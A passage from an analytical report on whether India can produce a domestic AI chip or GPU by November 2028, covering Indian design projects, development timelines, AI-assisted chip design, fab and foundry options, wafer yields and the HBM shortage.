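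The 7 nm processor is a CPU, like every other finished or planned chip in the SHAKTI and VEGA families. AJIT, from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, and VIKRAM, which the Indian space agency and the Mohali laboratory developed for spacecraft, are also CPUs. Every GPU server needs a CPU to run the operating system and send work to the GPUs, so an Indian server could combine a SHAKTI processor with somebody else's accelerator. The 7 nm project would help the institute prepare for a GPU mainly by giving it experience with an advanced process. The processor has the same gaps in matrix units and fast memory as C-DAC's finished chips.

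### Private companies

India has about 20% of the world's chip design engineers, according to the Press Information Bureau, but many of them work in the Indian offices of companies such as Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Engineers in India who have worked on a large GPU are therefore more likely to work in those offices than at C-DAC. A private company can hire them more easily than a government laboratory can.

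Former Intel and AMD executives founded Agrani Labs, which has about 100 employees, more than three times as many as C-DAC's team had at the start. The company is developing a compiler and system software as well as the GPU. The investment firm Peak XV Partners backs it, and it raised $8 million in seed funding in 2026, according to Indian Defense News. That is a small fraction of the roughly $200 million that its chief executive, Dheemanth Nagaraj, thinks a state-of-the-art chip can cost before it brings in any revenue.

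Nagaraj argues that AI tools now allow small teams to do design work that once required a large company. This is partly right, because much of chip design is writing and checking code, and AI has become very good at both. AI is less able to replace the experience Nvidia has gained over many generations of chips, and it does not shorten the months a foundry needs to make a chip. Agrani has not announced a working chip, so its 2028 launch depends on raising much more money soon and making few serious errors in its first design.

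Turiyam AI, another Indian company, may be further along. On 9 April 2026 it announced that it had run its "inference engine" on Rudra servers at C-DAC in Pune (Analytics Insight, *Turiyam AI Demonstrates Integrated Indian AI Stack*, 2026). Digitimes reported on what is apparently the same demonstration and quoted an executive who said that the company had put its own "GPU accelerator", a plug-in card, into the servers.

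The design that Digitimes describes has CPUs for control and a grid of tiles, each with matrix units and some local memory, so it is not strictly a GPU. In most processors with many cores, the hardware ensures that all cores see the same version of any piece of data. Turiyam left out this feature because inference only runs forwards through a model and software can assign different layers to different tiles. Leaving it out saves circuitry but makes the chip less suitable for other programs, a trade-off that Groq also made.

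If the card carried a chip of Turiyam's own design, it would be the most advanced Indian AI accelerator to run in a server. But an inference engine can also be software, and the press release describes the achievement as an Indian software stack on Indian servers. A startup can also put an early design on a large FPGA and sell the card as an accelerator. Both accounts rely on the company's word, and a speed measurement on a well-known model would resolve much of the uncertainty.

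The earliest private plan came from Ola, best known for its taxi app and electric scooters. In 2024 its AI affiliate Krutrim announced plans to release Bodhi-1, a mid-range chip for running language models, in 2026 and the more powerful Bodhi-2 in 2028. It also planned a server CPU and a small AI chip, probably for Ola's vehicles. Krutrim had Arm and the Canadian company Untether AI as partners but had not yet chosen a foundry, according to *India Targets 2026 for Its First Domestic AI Chip Development* (Nomad76, 2024).

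Choosing a foundry late is a problem because engineers have to fit the physical design to one foundry's process. Krutrim then lost a partner when Untether AI, which made inference chips, closed in June 2025 and AMD hired its engineers. Bodhi-1 would have to come out this month to be on schedule. An Indian AI chip is easy to announce, and Krutrim's plans in 2024 were as detailed as most of India's current plans.

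L&T Semiconductor Technologies, the chip design arm of the engineering group Larsen & Toubro, has an agreement with BharatGen, a government-funded project that develops language models for Indian languages. The partnership makes sense because BharatGen could tell the chip designers which number formats and how much memory its models need, and would also be a first customer. Unlike Agrani, L&T Semiconductor has the resources of a large industrial group behind it. But an agreement is a much weaker commitment than a design project with a budget and a tape-out date.

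### IIT Delhi's working GPU

The Indian Institute of Technology Delhi's micro-GPU is the only Indian design that is both running and indisputably a GPU. According to NDTV's *IIT Delhi Researchers Develop India's First Micro-Graphics Processing Unit*, its inventors say it is, to the best of their knowledge, the first working micro-GPU "from a university in India", a narrower claim than some headlines made.

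The design runs on a Spartan-7, a low-cost FPGA. The students wrote it as a description of registers and the logic between them, which engineers can load onto an FPGA or later convert into a dedicated chip. The Indian Express' *IIT-Delhi researchers build homegrown graphics chip for low-cost devices* reports that the team is now exploring a version with 8 to 16 cores, along with a compiler and graphics software. The team is looking for funding to have its own chip made. At 65 nm this would cost far less than an AI chip at an advanced node, so a small amount of government money could produce an Indian GPU by November 2028, though it would still be a chip for dashboards.

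The table shows how little of this hardware has run in public. "None known" means that no working chip appears to have been announced.

| Designer | Chip | Date given | Shown working |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DAC | AI chip, 2 nm | Mid-2028, or production-ready in 2029 | Test hardware, with no known performance figures |
| C-DAC | THEJAS64 and DHRUV64, small CPUs | Launched in 2025 | Finished chips |
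| C-DAC, MosChip and Socionext | AUM, supercomputer CPU, 5 nm | 2024 at first | None known |
| IIT Madras | SHAKTI server CPU, 7 nm | None | Earlier and simpler SHAKTI chips |
| Agrani Labs | Data-centre GPU | 2028 | None known |
| Turiyam AI | Inference accelerator | None known | Inference in C-DAC's servers, on hardware of uncertain origin |
| Krutrim (Ola) | Bodhi-1 and Bodhi-2, AI chips | 2026 and 2028 | None known |
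| L&T Semiconductor and BharatGen | No specific chip known | None known | None known |
| IIT Delhi | Micro-GPU for displays | None | Graphics on an FPGA |

### Building on an existing design

None of these teams has to design everything itself, and the options Vaishnaw set out in February 2025 all relied on an open-source or licensed design. C-DAC's engineers have since taken a more independent approach, and Mint describes their task as creating an Indian chip design that the country can patent. The two approaches can overlap, because a chip with Indian cores may still contain licensed circuits for its memory and network connections, which most chip companies buy from other firms.

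Open-source GPU designs exist, but they are far behind Nvidia's. Vortex, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses RISC-V instructions, and researchers have mostly run it on FPGAs. A team that started from Vortex would have a working example of how a GPU schedules threads, along with some software. It would still have to add competitive matrix units and a connection to HBM, then make the design run fast on an advanced manufacturing process.

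A commercial licence would save more time. The British company Imagination Technologies sells GPU designs, and the Chinese firm Innosilicon has built graphics cards with them. An Indian company could also license them, as C-DAC licensed Arm's cores for AUM. Its engineers would then mostly connect and test blocks that already work. Licensing finished cores did not get AUM to market on time, however. And designs that Imagination developed for graphics would need a lot more matrix hardware to be of much use for large language models.

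The government could also turn to Nvidia, with which it held talks in January 2026. An Nvidia chip would run existing AI software from the first day. But Nvidia has little reason to hand over its core designs, so India would more likely contribute a board, a server or some custom part around an Nvidia processor, which would hardly count as "a GPU chip of our own".

If Krishnan meant C-DAC's project, switching to licensed GPU cores would probably delay it, because the team has already settled on its own architecture. A project that has no team yet would almost certainly have to license cores, because it could hardly develop them from scratch and have them working on a chip by November 2028. It would need to sign the contract within the first few months of 2027.

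## What can be done in 24 months: the steps from design to working chip

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the best recent guide to how fast a newcomer can develop an AI accelerator. OpenAI designed it for inference with Broadcom, an American company that helps other firms turn their designs into finished chips. In their launch statement, OpenAI and Broadcom (2026) said that going from initial design to tape-out took nine months and suggested that this might be a record for an advanced chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, counted about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began to hire the team, to tape-out in November 2025. The two figures are compatible if hiring and planning took the first seven months.

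By late August 2026, OpenAI's engineers had been testing real chips for about three months, according to Shan and colleagues. The samples therefore arrived around May, six months after tape-out and 22 months after hiring began. Even at that speed, and with the backing of one of the world's best-funded AI companies, a project would use nearly all of Krishnan's 24 months before it had a chip to test.

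Most projects take longer than 24 months. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives 18 to 24 months as typical for an advanced chip, and Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* gives 18 to 36 months for commercial designs. Both ranges seem to end around tape-out, so waiting for sample chips would add more time.

### The steps in order

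Companies seldom publish how long each step takes, so the times below are rough estimates for a large accelerator. Many steps before tape-out overlap, so their times can't be added to get a total.

| Step | Takes in | Produces | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Intended uses, budget, choice of node | Specification and a simulator | 3–6 months |
| Writing the logic | Specification, licensed blocks | Code that describes the circuits | 4–9 months |
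| Verification | Code and specification | Bug reports, then evidence that the design is correct | 6–12 months |
| Testing on FPGAs | Code and early software | Bugs that only real programs expose | 3–9 months |
| Physical layout | Code and the foundry's process files | Layout file | 4–9 months |
| Tape-out | Layout file that has passed all checks | Data for the foundry's masks | Days to weeks |
| Fabrication | Masks and blank wafers | Wafers full of chips | 3–5 months |
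| Packaging | Chips and HBM stacks | Samples | 1–2 months |
| First power-on | Samples and test boards | A first running program | Days to weeks |
| Bug fixing | Test results | Workarounds or a corrected layout | 2–6 months |
| Second tape-out | Corrected layout | New samples | 3–6 months |
| Qualification | Chips of the final version | Evidence of reliability | 3–6 months |
| Volume production | Orders and foundry capacity | Chips for servers | 6–12 months |

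The architects decide how much arithmetic and memory the chip needs and use a simulator to predict how fast it will run. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI's simulator for Jalapeño comes within 5% of the chip's measured performance. Other engineers then write the logic as code. They usually buy some blocks, such as the circuits that connect to HBM, and wire them into the design.

Verification engineers simulate the code and compare its behaviour with the specification. Simulation is slow, so they also load the design onto FPGAs, which run real software much faster. A large accelerator does not fit on one FPGA, so they have to test part of it or split it across many.

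For the physical layout, engineers place the transistors and route the wires using electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software for designing and checking chips. At 1.5 GHz, every signal must pass through its stretch of logic within 0.67 billionths of a second. The engineers move and resize circuits until all signals arrive in time, and a late change to the logic can force them to repeat weeks of this work.

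Projects often fall behind schedule during verification. Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, surveyed 604 people who work on chips and FPGAs for its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Respondents reported spending roughly half of project time on verification, and most of their projects were late. Some faults stay hidden until there is a real chip to test. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes designs whose blocks each pass their own tests but fail when the blocks, firmware and power management have to work together.

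After tape-out, the foundry makes masks, the stencils for the circuit patterns, and builds up the chip layer by layer. Extra engineers cannot speed this up. When samples arrive, the team checks power, clocks and memory before trying a language model. Software can work around some faults, but others require a second tape-out. If the fault is only in the wiring, the foundry can use wafers it held back half-finished, which saves about three months compared with making every layer again. Qualification takes at least about six weeks, because a standard reliability test runs chips hot for 1,000 hours.

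### How often the first version is good enough

In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of chip respondents reported success with their first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. Harry Foster, who leads the study, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that the historical rate was around 30%. Siemens EDA changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the fall since then is better established than the longer decline from 30%. Foster wrote in Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* that the decline is especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. C-DAC has designed chips before, but it is just as new to large accelerators.

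These figures overstate the risk to a demonstration in November 2028, because a chip can work and still need a second tape-out before it is fit to sell. The first version of Jalapeño ran large models well in August 2026, while a second version, which was expected to deliver about 25% more performance per watt, was already in the fab. A flawed first version could be enough if the ministry wanted only a working sample, but a product would almost certainly need the second tape-out.

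The causes of such failures are a reason to license designs. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* summarises an older edition of the survey, in which faulty logic was the leading reason for a second tape-out, ahead of problems with analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield. Design errors and wrong or changing specifications caused more of the logic faults than ready-made blocks did.

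### Two calendars to November 2028

If samples again take six months to arrive and another month to run a language model, the chip must tape out by early April 2028 to meet Krishnan's deadline of early November 2028.

Allowing for one failed tape-out makes that date much earlier. The team would wait six months for the faulty samples, spend perhaps three months finding and correcting the fault, wait another six months for new samples, and need a month to get them running. That adds up to 16 months, so the first tape-out would have to be by early July 2027. If the fault were only in the wiring, the first tape-out could be as late as early October 2027.

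One calendar, for a project that starts from nothing, allows 16 months from first hire to tape-out, based on OpenAI's pace. The other, for a design whose logic already runs on FPGAs or small test chips, allows nine months to finish the logic, verification and layout.

| Milestone | Starting from nothing | Starting from test hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Team and architecture ready | June 2027 | November 2026 |
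| Tape-out | March 2028 | August 2027 |
| First samples | September 2028 | February 2028 |
| Samples run a language model | October 2028 | March 2028 |
| Second tape-out, if the first fails | December 2028 | May 2028 |
| New samples | June 2029 | November 2028 |
| New samples run a language model | July 2029 | December 2028 |

A new project could finish a month before the deadline if it were as fast as OpenAI's and the first samples worked, but one failed tape-out would make it miss the deadline. At the typical pace of 18 to 24 months to tape-out, samples would arrive between November 2028 and May 2029, even if hiring took no extra time.

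A design already on test hardware would be ready about eight months early, or only a month late after a complete failure. This assumes nine months to tape-out, which is optimistic if the test hardware holds only a few cores and the team has not yet verified the memory system.

By the same arithmetic, C-DAC has to tape out by about the end of November 2027 to meet its reported date of a working chip by the end of June 2028. The smaller desktop version, planned for mid-2027, should already have taped out, or should do so within the next month or two if C-DAC is using an older node with fewer layers. It might be among the designs that entered trial manufacturing by August 2026, in which case C-DAC should have samples by early 2027.

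A product takes much longer to deliver than a sample. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that qualification was still under way in August and that deployment would start by the end of the year, about 13 months after tape-out. Shan and colleagues don't expect most of the output until late 2027. At that pace, the project starting from scratch would have its first chips in use in April 2029 and reach volume in early 2030. The project starting from test hardware would have its first chips in use by September 2028 and reach volume in mid-2029. C-DAC's internal schedule, which calls for deployment by 2030, looks sensible by comparison.

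### How long other projects took

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an inference chip, went from design to use in its data centres in 15 months. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) write in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that Google hurried because it had projected in 2013 that it would have to double its data centres if its users searched by voice for three minutes a day.

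The engineers saved time by simplifying the design. The TPU plugged into existing servers, whose CPUs sent it instructions, so it did not have to fetch its own. The engineers left out support for sparsity because adding it would have delayed deployment, and they chose the size of the main on-chip memory partly to keep the compiler simple. Control logic, which is hard to design, took up only 2% of the chip. Google used a 28 nm process, the same node as DHRUV64.

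The project was also lucky. Norman Jouppi, its technical lead, recalled in Sato and Young's *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (2017) that Google shipped the first silicon without bug fixes, although it was still hiring the team during the design work.

A chip like the first TPU would be of little use to India now. The TPU ran models with 5 million to 100 million parameters. It read its memory at 34 GB a second, so it would need about two seconds per token for the 70 GB model used as an example earlier, even if that model fitted into its 8 GB of memory. It also could not train models. Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues (2020) call training a "much harder" problem, and Google first deployed a chip for it in 2017, two years after the first TPU.

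Moore Threads, a Chinese company, is a closer comparison for an Indian GPU built on licensed designs. A former head of Nvidia's China business founded it in October 2020, and it announced its first graphics cards 17 months later, reportedly using design IP from Imagination Technologies. Those cards were mainly for graphics. Another Chinese start-up, Biren, aimed at data-centre AI from the beginning and took about two years from its founding to tape out its BR100. The chip powered on roughly five months later, in March 2022, which is close to the time Jalapeño took between the same two steps. That October, new American export rules disrupted Biren's production at TSMC, even though its design worked.

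Baidu's Kunlun took seven years from concept to a commercially ready chip, according to Mint. Baidu had already run AI accelerators on FPGAs in the early 2010s, so the seven years probably include years of experiments before the chip project began. FuriosaAI in South Korea had samples of its second chip, RNGD, in spring 2024 but received its first volume deliveries only in January 2026.

The closest parallel to AUM is Rhea1, a European supercomputer CPU that the French company SiPearl began developing in 2019. SiPearl licensed Arm's Neoverse V1 core, the one C-DAC originally chose. Rhea1 was due around 2022 but taped out only in 2025. SiPearl spent years raising money and changed the number of cores during development, and licensing a ready-made core did not save enough time to offset these delays.

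| Chip | Start | Tape-out | First samples | First sale or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU | About 2013 | Not public | Not public | 2015 |
| Baidu Kunlun | Early 2010s, with FPGA work | Not public | Not public | 2020 |
| Moore Threads' first GPU | October 2020 | Not public | About late 2021 | 2022 |
| Biren BR100 | September 2019 | October 2021 | March 2022 | Launched August 2022 |
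| FuriosaAI RNGD | Company founded in 2017 | Not public | Spring 2024 | January 2026, in volume |
| SiPearl Rhea1 | 2019 | 2025 | Due early 2026 | None known |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Mid-2024 | November 2025 | About May 2026 | Planned for end of 2026 |

The leaders of the quick projects had done similar work before. Jouppi had been one of the principal architects of the MIPS processor. Richard Ho, who runs OpenAI's hardware programme, came from Google's TPU team, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI signs $10B chip deal with Broadcom* (2025). The projects were also narrow in scope. Jalapeño runs many different models, but it is for inference only and did not have to support software written for an older chip.

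OpenAI also bought a lot of outside help. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, while the Canadian manufacturer Celestica worked on the boards and racks. TechCentral's *OpenAI and Broadcom build a chip to rival Nvidia's Blackwell* reports that Meta, Amazon and Google have also gone to Broadcom or its rival Marvell for services and design IP that are hard to replicate in-house. TBPN Digest put OpenAI's own chip team at about 40 engineers, not many more than C-DAC's initial 30, but that count excludes Broadcom's staff. C-DAC's choice of partners may therefore affect its schedule more than the size of its own team.

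### What AI tools change

Agrani's chief executive, Dheemanth Nagaraj, believes AI tools let small teams do this work, and results from 2026 support him for small chips. In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), an AI agent turned a 219-word list of requirements into a verified layout for a RISC-V CPU in 12 hours. The design runs at 1.48 GHz and is about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011. It measures only 70 by 70 micrometres, and the H100 has more than 160,000 times its area.

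*Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that an AI agent took 80 hours to build an inference accelerator that runs on an FPGA. The agent's predecessor had trouble with architecture and timing and needed very precise specifications. Architect Labs similarly reported that an AI system wrote the logic, tests, firmware and drivers for Redwood in under two weeks. Peddie notes in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that Redwood is still a prototype on an FPGA, and R&D World reported that two human architects had drafted its specification.

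*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with a group of AI agents, took a small neural-network chip from design to tape-out (submission for manufacture) in five weeks. The design went on a shuttle, a production run that many designers share to split the cost.

A data-centre GPU needs much more than these designs, including HBM, advanced packaging and a layout with tens of billions of transistors. But large companies have also automated parts of that work. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that Nvidia's NVCell AI system can lay out the small standard circuits that make up a chip in one night, a job that used to take eight engineers about ten months. Nvidia also reports that an AI agent analyses signal timing about 60 times as fast as its engineers. OpenAI used its models to speed up design and verification,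 and says AI made Jalapeño's matrix units 10% smaller.

Making one task 60 times as fast can save a project no more than the time that task used to take. I-Connect007 (2026) reports that Cadence, another maker of EDA tools, promises to make validation cycles more than 40 times as fast, but in most companies AI is not yet part of the whole process. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) found that 82.8% of participants used AI beyond pilot projects, while only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across verification. The main obstacles were difficulty connecting it to existing tools, poor or missing data, and lack of trust in its results.

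First-silicon success fell between 2024 and 2026, even though AI was in wide use by the end of that period. Designs also became more complex, so the decline doesn't mean that AI made chips worse, but the tools have not yet made first attempts reliable. An agent that misreads a specification can write faulty logic and then tests that repeat the misreading, so somebody still has to check the logic and the tests independently.

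Agrani's own dates suggest that AI has so far reduced the company's staffing needs more than its development time. The company started in December 2024, according to Angel One's *AI Semiconductor Firm Agrani Labs Raises $8 Mn in Seed Round*, and plans to launch its GPU in 2028, at least three years later. In January 2026, according to Evertiq's *Indian AI semiconductor startup Agrani Labs raises $8M* (2026), it reported progress on architecture and product definition, which suggests that much of the detailed design was still to come. Oxmiq, a GPU company with about 45 employees, also argues for small teams in Jon Peddie Research's *Koduri builds the Arm model for AI GPUs*, but it licenses GPU designs to other companies and does not have to bring a whole chip to market.

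Krishnan's ministry is interested in these tools too. *Future of India's Semiconductor Industry* (2026), a roadmap from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, proposes a national mission for AI in chip engineering and shared access to EDA tools, design IP and shuttle runs. Krishnan wrote one of its forewords and welcomed the advice to use AI agents in design and packaging.

AI agents are improving fast, so an Indian team in 2027 will have better ones than OpenAI had in 2025. If those agents halved the nine months that OpenAI needed from initial design to tape-out, a project that started from nothing in November 2026 could tape out in October 2027 and have a working sample by May 2028. But if that tape-out failed completely, the team would not have a working chip until February 2029, three months after the deadline.

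## Where the chip could be made

No fab in India, operating or under construction, can make an AI processor like the one C-DAC is designing. The silicon would have to come from a foreign foundry, most likely TSMC, and any HBM from a South Korean or American company. India is better equipped for packaging and testing, though its plants can't yet do the kind of packaging most AI chips need.

### The fab at Dholera

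Tata Electronics is building India's first large silicon fab at Dholera in Gujarat, with process technology from Taiwan's Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC). The fab will cost about $11 billion and at full capacity should process 50,000 wafers a month, each a 300 mm disc of silicon that holds many chips. India Semiconductor Mission's *scheme statistics* lists the fab's products as power-management chips, display drivers and logic chips.

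Tata first planned to open the fab by the end of 2026. In July 2026 Vaishnaw said commercial operations would start in mid-2028. In September he said the first wafer was likely in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). Fabs normally run trial wafers for months before they sell any, so a first wafer later than early 2028 would put the mid-2028 start in doubt.

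Tata will start moving equipment into the building in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Equipment to make up about half of Tata Electronics' $11-bn chip fab cost*. That leaves six to eighteen months to install it and get the process working. ANI's *Tata Electronics Accelerates Dholera Semiconductor Fab Development* (2026) reported on 3 December that Tata's leadership considered the fab on track, which can only mean on track for the newer date.

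The fab's most advanced process, 28 nm, will come last. In Electronics For You's *Nodes Above 28nm Should Enter Commercial Production By 2028*, Amitesh Kumar Sinha, who heads the India Semiconductor Mission, expects nodes above 28 nm to be in commercial production by 2028 and 28 nm itself by 2029. In *Tata Electronics to launch India's first chip fab using older technology*, Sachdev and Phartiyal cited unnamed people who said the fab would start mostly at 90 nm. Tata replied that it had always planned to begin with 55 nm and 90 nm. But its parent group's annual report for the year to March 2025 had announced a start at 28 nm, so either the plan changed or the report was inaccurate.

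On these dates, Dholera could not make even DHRUV64, C-DAC's 28 nm processor, by November 2028.

Tata could not easily upgrade the fab to 5 nm either. TSMC and its rivals make chips at 5 nm and below with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each costs around $200 million, whereas Tata's supply chief says a piece of equipment for Dholera costs $1–3 million. ASML has agreed to supply technology for Dholera, according to TrendForce's *Tata's India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026), but a 28 nm fab needs only ASML's older machines. Tata would also need another partner, because its agreement with PSMC stops at 28 nm.

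India may build more advanced fabs later. Semicon 2.0 includes a roadmap to 3 nm and 2 nm, and when an interviewer asked Vaishnaw about fabs beyond Dholera, he answered "Many more" without naming a company, according to Financial Express' *India-made chips are now being exported* (2026). The ministry began accepting applications for new fabs in November 2026. The Dholera fab, which the Cabinet approved in February 2024, will have taken more than four years to open, even though it uses a process that was already old. At the same pace, a fab approved in 2027 would open in 2031. NITI Aayog is more cautious than the minister. In its roadmap, it calls leadership in advanced wafers a long-term aspiration and recommends that India concentrate for now on older nodes, packaging and special materials such as silicon carbide.

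### The laboratory at Mohali

The government's Semi-Conductor Laboratory in Mohali, which made C-DAC's THEJAS64, is the only place in India that can take a chip from design through fabrication to testing. It began operating in 1984, three years before TSMC was founded, but a fire in 1989 destroyed most of its machinery. It can now process 600 wafers a month, each 200 mm in diameter, at 180 nm.

Reports conflict on whether SCL Mohali will move beyond 180 nm chips. Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* describes an upgrade to cover nodes from 28 nm to 180 nm. But Mint's *SCL Mohali to retain 180nm chips, but will still be strategically key* reports that the laboratory's director general, Kamaljeet Singh, said it would stay at 180 nm. Singh is more convincing because he gave engineering reasons. He said even a move to 110 nm would mean larger wafers, entirely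 new machinery, three times the investment and a closure of three to four years.

The modernisation that Singh described would mostly add capacity, and it has not begun. The government chose three companies for the ₹4,500 crore project in December 2025. Mint's *India's oldest chip fab revamp awaits a green light* (2026) reported that the project was still waiting for Cabinet approval more than six months later, while officials argued with the state of Punjab over land for a separate expansion. The Mohali fab can make parts for spacecraft and thermal cameras, and chips that students design. It has no role in making an AI processor, except perhaps to supply small support chips for the same board.

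### What a 28 nm process could yield

AMD's Fiji, a large GPU from 2015, shows how much fits on a 28 nm chip. It has 8.9 billion transistors on 596 mm², or about 15 million per square millimetre, whereas Nvidia's H100 has about 98 million per square millimetre. A designer can't make up for the lower density with a much bigger chip, because lithography machines expose at most 858 mm² at a time. An 800 mm² chip with Fiji's density would hold 12 billion transistors. Matching the H100's 80 billion would take nearly seven of these chips, and matching Rubin's 336 billion would take 28.

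Chips made at 28 nm would also use more electricity for the same work. Switching a transistor takes energy roughly proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage, and both capacitance and voltage are higher at 28 nm.

Google's first TPU gives a rough idea of the penalty of using 28 nm. That 28 nm chip measured at most 331 mm², had a power limit of 75 W and performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Scaled up proportionally to 800 mm², it would perform about 222 trillion at 180 W. Nine of these larger chips would match one H100 on paper and draw about 1,600 W, compared with 700 W for the H100 and its HBM. Matching a Rubin would take 79. The estimate understates the penalty because the TPU handled only whole numbers and had very slow memory, and because it leaves out the power for links between the chips.

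A 28 nm chip could be useful for small models. With matrix units like the TPU's and ordinary laptop memory read at 100 GB a second, it could run a model with 3 billion parameters, at one byte each, at up to 33 tokens a second for one user. That is faster than most people read, and would be enough for an offline translator or a kiosk in a government office. The arithmetic would take very little of that time, so the old node would hardly slow the answers. The startup Mindgrove's 28 nm Vision chip is roughly in this class.

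A GPU made at 90 nm would have far fewer transistors than Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's G80, a 90 nm GPU from 2006, fitted 681 million transistors on 484 mm². At the same density, an 800 mm² chip would hold about 1.1 billion, or one-seventieth of the H100's total. A GPU for simple displays needs far fewer than 1.1 billion. IIT Delhi's team wants to make its micro-GPU at 65 nm and could probably adapt it to Dholera's 55 nm process. It is the only known Indian GPU design that an Indian fab might make around the time of Krishnan's deadline, and the Dholera fab would have to open on schedule and accept such a small order.

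### How many wafers India would need

Suppose India wanted 50,000 chips of 800 mm², slightly more than the number of GPUs now in the IndiaAI Mission's pool. A standard approximation for the number of whole chips on a wafer is:

N = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of a chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, this gives 88 − 24, or about 64 candidate chips.

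Some of them will have defects. If there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of 8 cm² has 0.8 on average. When defects fall at random, the share of chips with none at all is:

e^(−AD) = e^(−8 × 0.1) ≈ 45%

A is the chip's area and D is the density of defects. About 29 chips per wafer would therefore have no defects, so 50,000 chips would need roughly 1,700 wafers. The number of wafers depends heavily on how mature the process is. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, only 13 chips per wafer would have no defects, and the same order would need nearly 3,900 wafers.

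Chip companies do better than this because they also sell imperfect chips. An AI processor repeats the same core many times, so designers include some spares. Engineers test the cores and permanently switch off the faulty ones. The H100's design, for instance, has 144 streaming multiprocessors, and Nvidia sells it with 132 in use.

Suppose that cores, including spares, fill 70% of the Indian chip and that a defect in the other 30% ruins it. If the spares can replace nearly every defective core, only the remaining 2.4 cm² has to be free of defects. The yield rises to e^(−0.24), or 79%. Each wafer then provides about 50 usable chips, and 1,000 wafers are enough.

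Another remedy is to make two chips of 400 mm² and join them in one package, since a defect then ruins only half as much silicon. About 143 of these smaller chips fit on a wafer, and 67% would be free of defects and so need no spares. That makes 48 pairs, compared with 29 large chips. But the two halves have to exchange data very quickly, which makes packaging harder.

The obstacle to making the chip in India is the process node rather than manufacturing capacity. At its planned capacity, Dholera would process 1,700 wafers in about a day. Even if India used nine 28 nm chips in place of each H100-class chip, the 450,000 chips needed would take about nine days of Dholera's output at the same yield.

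### Foundries abroad

C-DAC's 2 nm design needs a foreign foundry. In June 2025 an official told Mint that India was unlikely to have a fab that could make such chips within five years, and that TSMC would probably mass-produce them. The published accounts do not name a foundry for the designs already in trial manufacturing.

TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in 2025. Samsung also has a 2 nm process and years of experience at 3 nm to 5 nm, and in July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla. Intel's 18A process is roughly comparable to 2 nm, but Intel has so far used it mostly for its own processors. Japan's state-backed Rapidus plans mass production at 2 nm from 2027. It is looking for small customers, which would suit C-DAC, but it has never mass-produced chips. China's SMIC makes advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, but India is very unlikely to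 choose it for a project meant to provide strategic independence.

Switching between these foundries late in the project would delay the chip by many months, because C-DAC would have to redo the layout and license new versions of blocks such as the HBM connection.

An order for 1,700 wafers would take less than an hour of TSMC's total capacity, which Mint puts at 1.4 million wafers a month. But most of that capacity is at older nodes, and Apple is already using 2 nm chips in its latest iPhones. Large customers reserve advanced capacity well ahead and often pay deposits, and a foundry has little reason to disappoint them for a buyer that may never order again.

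A small customer usually starts by signing a confidentiality agreement to get the foundry's design files. It then buys space on a shuttle run to make test chips. For volume production, it can go through a design-services company such as Taiwan's GUC or Alchip, which orders wafers for many clients and has more standing with the foundry. C-DAC has already used such a company, Japan's Socionext, for AUM, its delayed supercomputer CPU. C-DAC would also have to forecast its orders and probably pay in advance, which can be awkward for a public body whose budget Parliament approves one year at a time. American rules on foundries can also complicate an order.

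Indian teams have some experience with foreign foundries. Government design schemes had led to seven fabricated chips by August 2026, some at nodes as advanced as 12 nm, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026). No Indian fab can make a 12 nm chip, so those must have been made abroad.

C-DAC's task would be easier with an older process. Groq made its first chip at 14 nm, with 230 MB of a type of memory called SRAM on the processor. SRAM has shrunk very little since 5 nm, so if C-DAC's chip relies on it as Groq's do, a 5 nm version could hold nearly as much memory as a 2 nm one. The 5 nm process also has fewer unknowns and more design blocks for sale, but the chip's arithmetic would use more power.

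### The shortage of fast memory

If the chip uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it will depend on another scarce foreign product. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. In October 2025, SK hynix told investors that customers had already reserved its entire 2026 output of HBM and other memory. Micron said in December 2025 that it had agreed on prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM, and that it expected memory to stay scarce beyond 2026.

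The shortage has spread to the ordinary memory in phones and computers. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about as much wafer area as three gigabytes of ordinary memory, so making more HBM for AI chips leaves less capacity for the ordinary kind. Prices rose steeply, and Micron decided to end its consumer memory business, Crucial. New fabs will add supply from 2027, but they take years to reach full output, and AI companies will compete for much of the new supply.

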